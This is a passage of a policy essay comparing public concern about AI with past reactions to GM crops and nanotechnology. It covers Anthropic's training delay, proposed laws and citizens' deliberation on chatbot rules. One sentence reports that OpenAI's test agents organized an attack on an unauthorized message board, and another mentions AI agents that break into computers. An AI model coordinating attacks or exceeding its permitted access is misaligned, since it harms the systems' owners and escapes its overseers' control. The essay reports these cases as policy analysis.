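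The best evidence of outside pressure concerns employees and recruits. Amodei writes that when candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in it, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Some researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the Sanders bill. Because AI researchers are scarce and can easily change jobs, a company may worry more about losing a few dozen of them than about the views of millions of people who keep using its chatbot.

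How much time did Anthropic's delay buy? The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, put it into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. So a delay of 42 days loses well over nine-tenths of its length:

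3 / 42 ≈ 7%

The main reason is that Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research, so the eventual model can benefit from whatever the company's staff learn in the meantime. Competitors also continue their work. The 14-day wait could have a larger effect if it continued throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research. The group predicts that full automation of that research would then come about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all office work about four weeks later.

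These figures are medians from wide ranges. The group openly favours a pause, but it is not obvious whether that would push its estimate up or down. The estimate also covers only the effect on speed, and six weeks of security work could prevent a theft without causing any delay.

### Bad rules or too few

Many people in the industry, and some outside it, fear that public alarm will lead to bad laws. They can point to the Sanders bill, which includes 20-year sentences and a definition that might cover products already on sale. Strict rules can also protect the large companies that can afford to comply, and they can stay in force long after the alarm fades. The EU's GM rules outlasted the scare that produced them by more than two decades. Even a local ban may block more than intended. A complete ban stops students from using AI for explanations as well as to do their work for them, and a Stanford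 review of AI in education, which Education Week described in November 2026, found that students generally learned more from the explanations.

Public concern could instead fade before adequate rules exist. European regulators took more than 15 years to require specific safety data on nanomaterials, and they faced little public pressure to move faster. In the United States, the federal commitments on frontier AI are voluntary, and a developer that breaks California's law risks a fine of $1 million per violation. The companies can end their own restraint whenever they like. Anthropic's delay lasts weeks, but Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China.

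The evidence so far supports the second worry more than the first. No national legislature has passed anything like the Sanders bill, Newsom vetoed the stronger California bill, and the EU postponed rules it had already adopted. But this could change abruptly. After a serious accident, two-thirds of Congress might vote for whatever text was ready, so the quality of the law would depend on work done beforehand.

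In his essay, Amodei proposes compulsory risk assessments, government or licensed testing, and evaluators inside each company. He also suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Lifland supports this but wants a longer wait, because his group estimates from its model that the proposed one would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Casar's proposed ban targets the same activity, so Amodei's company and one of its fiercest critics in Congress now both want to limit it.

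They would still have to agree on what a ban should cover. AI companies have used models for years to filter data and speed up their chips, and Amodei considers this unremarkable. A ban on all AI-assisted research would stop this ordinary engineering. A ban only on AI that builds its successor without human involvement would have no immediate effect, because no AI does this yet.

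## Public deliberation on AI and what it changed

Millions of people were already using ChatGPT when companies and campaigners began holding organized public discussions of AI in 2023, so the discussions came too late to count as upstream engagement for the first chatbots. They came at a slightly earlier stage for AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions. In *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project announced that it was joining a forum on agents and acknowledged that companies were already deploying them, and so settling many of the questions in practice.

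The main exercises differed widely in size and sponsor:

| Exercise | Sponsor | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, November 2023 | Connected by Data, a British campaign group | 11 people from across England, chosen by lot | What people hoped for from AI, and their part in decisions about it |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | 1,002 US adults, recruited by a survey company | Rules for a chatbot |
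| Community Forum on Generative AI, 2023 | Meta, with Stanford University | 1,545 people in four countries | How chatbots should behave |
| Belgian citizens' panel, February–April 2024 | Belgium's foreign ministry | 60 people, chosen by lot | How AI should develop in Europe |
| Collective alignment, 2025 | OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | How a chatbot should answer on sensitive subjects |
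| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, with Stanford | 503 people in the United States and India | How people should use AI agents |

### Citizens' panels in Britain and Belgium

The People's Panel met while governments held the first AI Safety Summit in England, but it had no formal role there. Its members spent four days trying AI tools, questioning experts and watching the summit's livestream, according to an essay published by the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity. Their first recommendation was a global governing body for AI that included citizens (Davies (2023), *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*). The panel gained useful introductions afterwards, but these did not amount to a government decision. The organizers took a summary to an industry conference, and some members joined discussions of AI in schools (Connected by Data (2024)).

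The Belgian government held a citizens' panel on AI during its six-month presidency of the Council of the EU. According to the presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the organizers sent 16,200 letters to random addresses and received 1,170 offers to take part. From these they drew 60 people, with extra places for the young, and paid each €320 for three weekends. The panel agreed almost unanimously on nine messages. It wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, a person involved throughout important decisions, and global agreements led by the EU.

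The panel came too late to influence the AI Act, because EU negotiators had agreed on the text in December 2023, two months before the panel's first weekend. In a statement published on Press Club Brussels, the presidency acknowledged "some distance" between the citizens' concerns and the Act, especially over deepfakes and the environment. The EU's 2026 ban on "nudifier" apps followed the Grok scandal, and nobody has shown that the panel contributed to it.

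In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) argue that the panel gave a democratic appearance to policies the EU had already chosen. They observed the sessions and found that the organizers treated the development of AI as inevitable. More than 40 experts took part, but none came from trade unions or digital rights groups. The organizers also changed the speakers for the last weekend because they thought participants had been too critical of AI early on.

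These are serious faults in the process. The claim that the results served large technology companies is less convincing, because the panel suggests a tax on robots in its report and warns that leaving AI to a few companies could endanger democracy.

A later assembly in French-speaking Switzerland was paired with a public survey. The EPFL AI Center, at a Swiss technical university, reports that the survey came first and that the assembly then spent four full days writing proposals for political authorities.

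### A chatbot trained on the public's rules

Collective Constitutional AI went further than the panels because its sponsors trained a model on the results. It builds on Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. The model writes pairs of answers, an AI system judges which one fits a principle better, and further training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can read and debate such a list more easily than thousands of ratings by paid workers.

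Anthropic's staff had put together the constitution for its chatbot, Claude. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe asking the American public for another. Their sample matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never read or talked about generative AI.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, and everyone had to vote on 30 before writing a new one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they thought a constitution could not achieve, 275 statements remained.

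The software then sorted participants into two groups, A and B, by how they had voted. Each statement received a score:

score = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

Suppose that group A is twice as large as group B, and that 95 percent of A and 60 percent of B agree with a statement. Then 83 percent of all participants agree, but the statement scores only 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. If 90 percent of each group agreed with a second statement, it would score 0.81. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would pass.

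*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this, since no statement could pass unless at least 72 percent of each group agreed with it. But it protects only the groups that the software finds. People with a rare disability, for instance, would be scattered across both groups and could not block a statement.

The researchers started with the highest-scoring statements and worked down until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. They merged similar statements and turned each one into an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and making answers accessible to people with disabilities.

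Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, the public one or Anthropic's standard one:

| Measure | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language test | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 (± 9) | 8 (± 9) |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 (± 9) | 22 (± 9) |

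The ratings use the Elo scale from chess. A gap of 22 points means raters would prefer the standard model about 53 percent of the time, and the difference was barely statistically significant. The public's rules therefore made the model little or no worse at its job.

The public model showed less bias than the standard model in all nine categories of a social bias test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The test consists of questions about people that can't be answered from the information given, and it measures whether the model falls back on stereotypes. The public model was also more willing to answer questions about facts that some people dispute. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model declined to answer.

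On questions from political opinion surveys, however, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less similar to those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often refused to give an opinion. The result is consistent with what participants asked for, since people may want a chatbot to be impartial without wanting it to share their views.

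Because everything else was the same, the constitutions must have caused the differences, but it is less certain that the public's values did. The public constitution was also less repetitive and more often described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour, and either of these might have reduced bias. Huang and colleagues also did not directly measure how well the models followed their principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate whether a model trained this way follows a particular principle.

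The public model was an experiment, and Anthropic did not replace Claude's constitution with the public one. But when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights taken from this research. This was a small change to the constitution of a product that many people used.

### What other companies did with the results

In 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic input to AI. It presented them as a complement to government regulation, according to Democracy Technologies' *Open AI's grant for deliberative processes*. Two years later OpenAI compared public preferences with its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave.

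In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants read prompts on subjects where people disagree and ranked four possible answers to each. An AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 percent of the time. That figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's preferences, because the model had already learned from data on human preferences. The rankings differed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

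OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, adopted some, and postponed or rejected others. It argued that someone judging a single answer may not consider wider dangers, such as large-scale political manipulation. This is a fair point, but the problem is partly a result of OpenAI's design, in which people ranked answers individually and never discussed the trade-offs. The company also did not check the final proposals with the participants. It was less willing to change its highest-level rules, so the public had more say over a chatbot's ordinary behaviour than over its firm limits.

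Stanford's forums use deliberative polling, in which a sample of the public answers questions, reads balanced material, talks in small groups, questions experts and then answers again. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that participants in the 2025 forum favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They became more open to riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completed an action.

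The sponsors' published reactions were warm but vague. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of areas the company already focused on, and Meta's vice president for AI policy praised the cooperation between companies and researchers. Neither named a product that would change. Stanford planned to hold another forum with more companies in 2026.

### Did discussion raise or lower concern?

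Polls give only broad indications of how people would judge particular rules, as Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes. Deliberation can show how opinions change when people have time and information. The Belgian organizers gave panel members the same questionnaire at the start and the end, with 1 meaning complete disagreement and 5 complete agreement:

| Statement | Average before | Average after |
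|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| There are many useful applications for AI | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| I trust the European institutions | 3.5 | 3.4 |

Concern clearly fell in the Belgian panel, whereas the closed groups in Britain's GM debate and the London focus groups on nanotechnology had grown more worried. But the Belgian result is weak evidence about the wider public. Only 7 percent of the people invited had volunteered, and the panel already overwhelmingly believed that AI was useful. The panel had no comparison group, and the change of speakers may have made opinion more favourable.

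The fall in concern about jobs is also hard to reconcile with the panel's report, which warns of unemployment, lower pay and a threat to many professions. Perhaps members had come to think that governments could prevent these harms. If so, they were less afraid but still wanted action, which a poll measuring only worry would not have shown.

Chatbot users and non-users started Meta's forum with different opinions, for example on whether a chatbot should be allowed to be offensive. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reports that both groups moved towards each other. Ordinary surveys also find large gaps between users and non-users. The forum's result suggests that some of this disagreement comes from what people have seen and heard, and can change.

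A comparison group makes such changes easier to interpret, as it did in the study of Vermont's GM labels. In October 2025 Stanford held a deliberation on Colorado's AI law with 254 participants and compared them with 340 people in control groups (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). The law covers automated decisions in areas such as housing and healthcare, so even with control groups, the deliberation could reveal little about fear of more powerful AI.

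### Who chooses the question, and who has to answer

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned deliberative projects. A company that pays for a discussion can keep awkward subjects out of it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists its guiding questions as how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them, which leaves participants little room to say they don't want agents at all.

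As partial safeguards, academics and non-profit groups checked Stanford's briefing material for balance, and Anthropic's participants wrote most of the statements themselves. Public sponsorship does not solve the problem, since Belgium's government also left the case against developing AI off the agenda.

No sponsor had to act on the results, whereas many of the American votes on data centres were binding. Giving a thousand unelected people the final word would be hard to justify, but a sponsor could promise in advance to respond to each recommendation with reasons. OpenAI came closest to this by explaining in general terms why it turned some proposals down.

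A panel of 60 people measures public opinion less precisely than a survey of 1,000. Even a perfectly random sample of 60 has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. A panel can still produce good arguments, but those arguments have to reach the rest of the public, and very few journalists came to the Belgian sessions.

Participants in these exercises could influence how a chatbot talks or when an agent should ask permission, but nobody asked them about the largest decisions, which are how fast companies should build more powerful systems and whether to build them at all. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) writes of the race to build machines that can replace people, "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." Lovely is right that no one voted for it. Most Americans do think AI is developing too fast, but the claim that they wouldn't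 vote for the race is still a guess.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang (2026), propose a global citizens' assembly on that question, independent of companies and governments. They compare the AI race to a hunt in which the hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate. Each would prefer a share of the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will leave to catch a hare. Landemore and Tang argue that companies and countries might similarly slow down together if each could see the others doing so. Inspectors would check what happens inside the companies, and the assembly would act as a witness that every side could believe.

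The assembly's weak point is that Washington and Beijing would both have to trust it, and neither is obliged to listen to it. A campaign with a more modest aim, Citizens' Track on AI, published recommendations in July 2026 for including citizens' deliberation in the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum.

Time is another obstacle. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* favours in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, leading to a global assembly, but concedes that this would take a few years and that there may not be enough time. Belgium's panel involved only one country and still took four and a half months from the first invitations to the closing ceremony, more than three times the six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026.

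## Whether GM crops and nanotechnology are good guides to AI

In 2018, four years before ChatGPT came out, the physicist Jim Al-Khalili, incoming president of the British Science Association, warned of a public backlash against AI like the one against GM food. He feared that the technology would then fall short of its potential in Britain, according to City A.M.'s *Top scientist warns that artificial intelligence could suffer a 'backlash'*. Later writers have drawn three different lessons from GM crops and nanotechnology. Some want AI developers to consult widely, as nanotechnology's developers did. Others want campaigners to copy the GM protests, and a third group wants governments to avoid the caution that Europe showed towards GM crops.

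### Nanotechnology as a model of early engagement

Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley argued in The Conversation in 2023 that nanotechnology did well because its developers and regulators listened early to many groups, including activists and people with no technical background. They saw the reverse in AI, where the White House was mainly consulting the chief executives of AI companies and Senate hearings favoured technical experts.

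Maynard knew the history from the inside because he had co-chaired the American government's working group on nanotechnology's health and environmental effects. But the philosopher Ronald Sandler gave a less flattering account at the time. In *Nanotechnology* (2009), he found that the main documents of the national nanotechnology programme usually gave ethical and social questions a few sentences at the end of a section. Work on safety and public education got more attention, but Sandler reported serious concerns that even this was poorly organized, citing a 2006 assessment by Maynard among his sources.

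Public consultation probably did not keep people calm about nanotechnology, since it reached few of them and they were already calm before it began. A technology can also sell well while regulators still lack the data to judge its safety, as they did with many nanomaterials.

Maynard and Dudley's more modest claim, that people can often understand what a technology will do to them without understanding it in detail, is sound. Residents' discussions of nanoparticles in Halifax and east London support it. AI, however, is past the early stage. Companies have since consulted thousands of people, but mostly about how a chatbot should behave.

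### GM protests as a model for a pause

In *Go Mobilize?* (2023), Charlie Harrison asked whether protests could pause AI development in the United States, as they had helped to halt GM approvals in Europe. Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of GM crops and surveyed six historians, but spent only about ten hours on what that history meant for AI. Harrison had also taken part in AI protests.

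The GM case encouraged Harrison because opinion changed so fast. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 33 to 51 percent in Britain, from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 51 to 81 percent in Greece. The protests were small, and two of the events that Harrison thinks set off the change, the BSE crisis and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, had no logical connection with GM crops. In 2023 there had been no such "trigger event" for AI, and no party in power wanted a pause. Harrison considered the lack of political allies the main obstacle and concluded that a pause would be hard to win in the short term.

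Some of this has changed. Harrison suggested that a strike by AI safety researchers might be a trigger event, and the resignations of 2026 came close to that. Sanders and Casar now support a pause, though they proposed it to a Republican-controlled Congress. On the other hand, Harrison thought the biotechnology lobby of the 1990s had been stronger than the AI lobby. That industry spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003, or roughly $23 million a year. Meta alone reported spending more than that yearly average in 2025, though its total covers lobbying on all subjects.

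Harrison also attributes much of the GM protests' success to decentralized government, which gave campaigners many places to apply pressure. But the United States has many such places too. European campaigners' biggest advantage was that they only had to prevent approvals. An American company needs no approval to train a model, so its opponents have to get a new law passed. They have had more success opposing data centres, which often need local permission.

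One reader objected that Europe's rules on GM crops were a mistake, and Harrison agreed that Europe had over-regulated the crops. A protest can succeed even when its cause is mistaken, so the GM case may be a guide to how campaigners can win but not to whether they should. Another reader proposed counting how many protest movements look right in hindsight. Harrison replied that many AI researchers are themselves protesting, which makes the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a journal founded by scientists from the atomic bomb project, a closer comparison than the campaigners against GM crops.

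### GM crops as a warning against precaution

The Brussels Signal opinion article *EU’s vain desire to be AI regulatory boss* (2024) argues that precaution leads to policy based on worst-case scenarios. It says that panic over "Frankenfoods" led the EU to ban useful crops such as drought-resistant seeds and golden rice, and that the AI Act repeats the error by requiring checks on high-risk uses before any harm has occurred.

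The comparison is exaggerated. The EU never singled out golden rice, whose intended growers were mostly in Asia and outside European law. The AI Act is also much less strict than the GM rules, because every GM crop needs approval while most uses of AI don't. But the article is right that the harm from blocking a technology is easy to miss, since accident reports don't include children who go short of vitamin A because a crop arrived late.

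Whether caution is worth its cost depends partly on the size of the feared loss. Suppose that a rule costs *C*, and that it removes a share *e* of a risk with probability *p* and loss *L*. The rule is worth having if:

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

If a disaster would cost 20 times as much as a rule that halves its risk, the rule is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster without it is above 10 percent. If the disaster would cost 10,000 times as much, a chance above 0.02 percent is enough. Europe's experience with GM crops can therefore show that precaution is expensive without showing that it would not be worthwhile for AI. This reasoning also explains why critics worry, because a big enough imagined disaster can justify almost any rule. Supporters of a rule therefore need evidence that the danger is real and that the rule would reduce it.

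The computer scientist Oren Etzioni predicts in GeekWire (2026) that hostility to AI-written text will fade as hostility to GM food did. He argues that readers cannot tell the difference, the text costs almost nothing to produce, and voluntary labels will serve the few who care. Evidence from the United States supports the comparison. Weedkiller-tolerant soya rose from 17 percent of US soya acreage in 1997 to 96 percent in 2025, and a study of sales data found that the national GM label hardly changed what shoppers bought.

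Europe fits Etzioni's argument less well. Etzioni cites a fall in European concern about GM food from 63 percent in 2005 to 27 percent in 2019, but the two surveys asked different questions. However much concern has fallen, most European farmers still don't grow GM crops. Being hard to recognize doesn't always help a product, either. British shoppers accepted GM tomato paste, which was labelled, but resented GM soya, partly because they couldn't identify it. Etzioni's forecast is also about text, so it has little bearing on AI agents that break into computers.

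### The older dispute over "the next GM"

Scholars argued about such comparisons when nanotechnology was new. Many of its supporters believed that public reaction to GM crops had gone from "wow" to "yuck" and that reaction to nanotechnology might do the same. Thompson (2008) notes that researchers often cited opposition to GM organisms or nuclear power as the reason for studying nanotechnology's social effects.

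*Nanophobia-phobia* (2006) reports two objections by Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology. The first is that the "yuck" reaction had been there from the start, since people had worried about gene splicing in the 1970s. The second is that much of the talk about public fear of nanotechnology came from insiders and commentators, not the public. Rip called this "nanophobia-phobia", a fear of other people's fear.

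In *From Bio to Nano*, Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues (2006) thought a direct comparison of GM crops and nanotechnology was probably of limited value. They were more interested in how British institutions had handled GM crops, and interviewed ten people who had been involved, including regulators, scientists and campaigners. They noted that many people thought nanotechnology's commercial success and public acceptance depended on whether it would be "the next GM". They criticised officials in the GM dispute for assuming that objectors had misunderstood the risk because newspapers and campaigners had misled them. Many people were in fact objecting to corporate control of food, or to decisions that seemed already made. The national campaign groups were slow to act, and Greenpeace was unsure what to do next after its first protest against imported soya in 1996. The paper draws partly on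 its authors' own experience of these campaigns, so it is not neutral.

The other finding by Kearnes and colleagues is more useful for AI. British regulators assessed GM crops with methods developed for nuclear power and chemicals, which they call fighting "the last war". An advisory committee judged each crop separately. Its former chairman, John Beringer, told the researchers that one insect-resistant crop might do little harm to birds, but that the effect would be enormous if every farm grew such crops. He asked where the mechanism was "to put it all together".

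One popular proposal is to regulate AI by specific application instead of under general rules. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American free-market think tank AEI, recommends this approach for generative AI. Application-specific rules may suit a medical chatbot, but they could miss dangers that arise when many systems interact, as when OpenAI's test agents organized an attack on an unauthorized message board.

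Ronald Sandler and W. D. Kay argued in 2006, correctly, that comparing nanotechnology to GM crops overstated the chance of a backlash. They also thought the comparison misled people about the purpose of public engagement. Sandler later called it a common misconception that ethical work exists "to secure public acceptance", because people's concerns are often neither ignorant nor baseless.

Al-Khalili's 2018 warning is open to the same criticism, because it presents the public mainly as a threat to a useful technology. Many AI insiders now fear the technology more than the public's reaction to it. Campaigners can also treat the public as something to manage. Harrison, for example, advises protest groups to talk about injustice because arguments about risk do not mobilize people. Whatever its merits as strategy, this is advice on how to produce a reaction.

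### Seven differences that affect amplification

Seven features seem likely to affect whether concern grows. On most of them, AI does not closely match either technology:

| Feature | GM crops in Europe | Nanotechnology | AI | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people refuse it? | Yes, once shops labelled or removed it | Seldom, because few knew where it was | They can avoid a chatbot, but not always AI at work or in decisions about them | GM soya before shops removed it |
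| Do users see benefits? | Few did | Most expected some but could name few | Many do, but doubt that society gains | Neither |
| Is it one thing or many? | A few crops | Many materials and products | Many uses, built on a few leading models | Mostly nanotechnology |
| Who sounds the alarm? | Campaigners and a few scientists | Mainly university scientists | Developers and their employees, among others | Neither |
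| How concentrated are the firms? | Very | Not very | Very, at the frontier | GM crops |
| How fast does it change? | Slowly | Slowly | Very fast | Neither |
| How bad is the worst case? | Serious but limited, in most accounts | Extinction in theory, which experts soon dismissed | Extinction, which many experts take seriously | Neither |

*Refusal* matters because people resent risks that others choose for them. Rutgers University found in the summer of 2026 that 31 percent of employed Americans said their job required them to use AI. About three-quarters wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when AI was judging people. MIT Technology Review, as summarized in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), suggests that people are less frustrated with AI itself than with companies pushing it into every part of life. This resembles the complaint about unlabelled soya. But a few supermarket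 chains could take GM soya off most British shelves, and nobody has similar control over AI.

Americans use AI products constantly but expect little benefit from AI in general, whereas people expected nanotechnology to be beneficial even though many could not name a product. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39 percent of Americans think AI does more harm than good, 9 percent think it does more good than harm, and 52 percent think the two are equal. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that majorities in most countries see more benefit than drawback, so the United States is not typical.

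The usefulness of AI products may also protect existing AI from restrictions more than it protects future AI. Harrison points out that a limit on training future models need not take away the ones people already use. In April 2023, 69 percent of Americans in one poll supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, as did 51 percent in another poll with different wording.

Whether a technology counts as one thing or many depends on how broadly people define it. Kuzma and Najmaie chose genetic engineering as a parallel for nanotechnology because both have uses in medicine, food and industry. Genetic engineering was therefore as diverse as nanotechnology, but people still singled out food. According to the Sentience Institute, an American research organization, support for medical biotechnology has consistently been higher than support for food biotechnology. AI's diversity may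 protect it as a whole from public opposition without protecting a particular use, such as an app that makes fake nude pictures.

A shared name can also unite people with different complaints. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* observes that people no longer use the word "nanotechnology" much in ordinary conversation, which would make the technology hard to campaign against. But many products are labelled "AI", so someone annoyed by a search engine and someone afraid of human extinction can both say they are against AI.

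How much people believe a warning depends partly on who gives it. Harrison notes that campaigners against GM crops had no allies inside Monsanto. Some of the best-known warnings about AI, however, come from people who build it. This makes the warnings harder to dismiss as ignorant, but critics can more easily call them marketing. Protesters are also more restrained, because disruptive tactics could alienate sympathetic researchers at the companies.

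*Concentration* of an industry in a few companies gives critics a clear opponent. Harrison estimates that three companies held about half of the GM seed market in the late 1990s. AI's leading developers are also few, but far richer. Monsanto was worth about $47 billion in today's money, and Anthropic's prospectus describes a path to a valuation more than 40 times that. Stopping a few American companies would leave their Chinese competitors free to continue, a problem European opponents of GM crops did not face in the same way.

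The difference in speed may limit the comparison most. Farmers grew GM crops with much the same two traits for decades, so scientists had time for hundreds of studies. By the time a study of an AI model appears, the model's maker may already have replaced it. Each new ability can therefore revive concern, and reassurance based on last year's model soon goes out of date. But people also adopt AI quickly. Springer Nature Research Communities' *AI is already here* (2026) warns that the speed and breadth of this adoption may leave societies less time to influence it before habits become fixed.

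A sensible response to a technology depends partly on its worst case. When StarLink maize got into food without approval, companies could recall the products and regulators could learn from the failure. If the most serious warnings about AI are correct, there may be no chance to learn afterwards. That possibility makes waiting for conclusive evidence more dangerous, but it is not evidence that the warnings are correct.

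### What two striking cases cannot show

GM crops are famous because they caused a huge public dispute, and nanotechnology became a standard comparison because so many people expected it to cause one. Someone looking for the causes of the backlash against GM crops will find secretive companies, disagreement among experts and campaigners with memorable slogans, but plenty of technologies that caused no backlash and were forgotten may have had all three.

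Two cases are also too few to tell so many explanations apart. If each of the seven features could only be present or absent, there would be 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, and GM crops and nanotechnology would represent only two. The two technologies differ in several respects at once, so an effect attributed to one difference may be due to another.

Comparing uses of one technology is more informative than comparing different technologies, because more things stay constant. People worried more about genetic engineering in food than in medicine, and more about nanotechnology in food than in most other uses. The evidence that uses and benefits affect how much people worry is therefore stronger than the evidence for any lesson about early consultation, which rests largely on nanotechnology as a whole.

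The choice of cases can also determine the conclusion. Brussels Signal chose GM crops and fracking, and concluded that fear makes Europe reject useful technology. Guest (2026), in *We've been here before!*, chose tobacco and a set of European Environment Agency case studies on ignored warnings, and concluded that AI companies are knowingly misleading the public. Each set contains mostly one kind of mistake, either rejecting useful technology or ignoring warnings of harm.

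Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to deal with this in the agency's 2013 report. They collected 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms and judged that only four were. This is useful evidence that people call warnings false too readily, but it does not show what share of all warnings turn out to be false. Some of the 88 cases were also still in dispute.

Nuclear power would be another good test. Kearnes and colleagues describe it as an earlier technology that attracted wider political anxieties. Like AI, it involves a small number of powerful organizations and a frightening worst case. People opposed it even though electricity is extremely useful, perhaps because electricity from other sources works just as well. The reaction also varied by country. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear plants.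 Anyone drawing a lesson from the technology's features alone would have to explain why the same features led to such different policies.

Early gene splicing is more like AI in that researchers themselves raised the alarm. In 1974 prominent researchers published a letter asking colleagues to suspend some experiments, the first such letter in the history of science according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023). The next year, scientists agreed on safeguards at a conference in Asilomar, California. The US government issued safety guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years. Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments in 1976, asked a panel of residents to study them, and then allowed them with extra safeguards.

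The pause in gene-splicing research in the 1970s worked partly because most of the scientists depended on government grants, whereas AI companies mostly spend their own money. The history of gene splicing also gives reason to doubt that early restraint and consultation will settle a controversy for good. They helped to calm the argument about laboratory research in the 1970s, but did not calm the argument about GM food two decades later.
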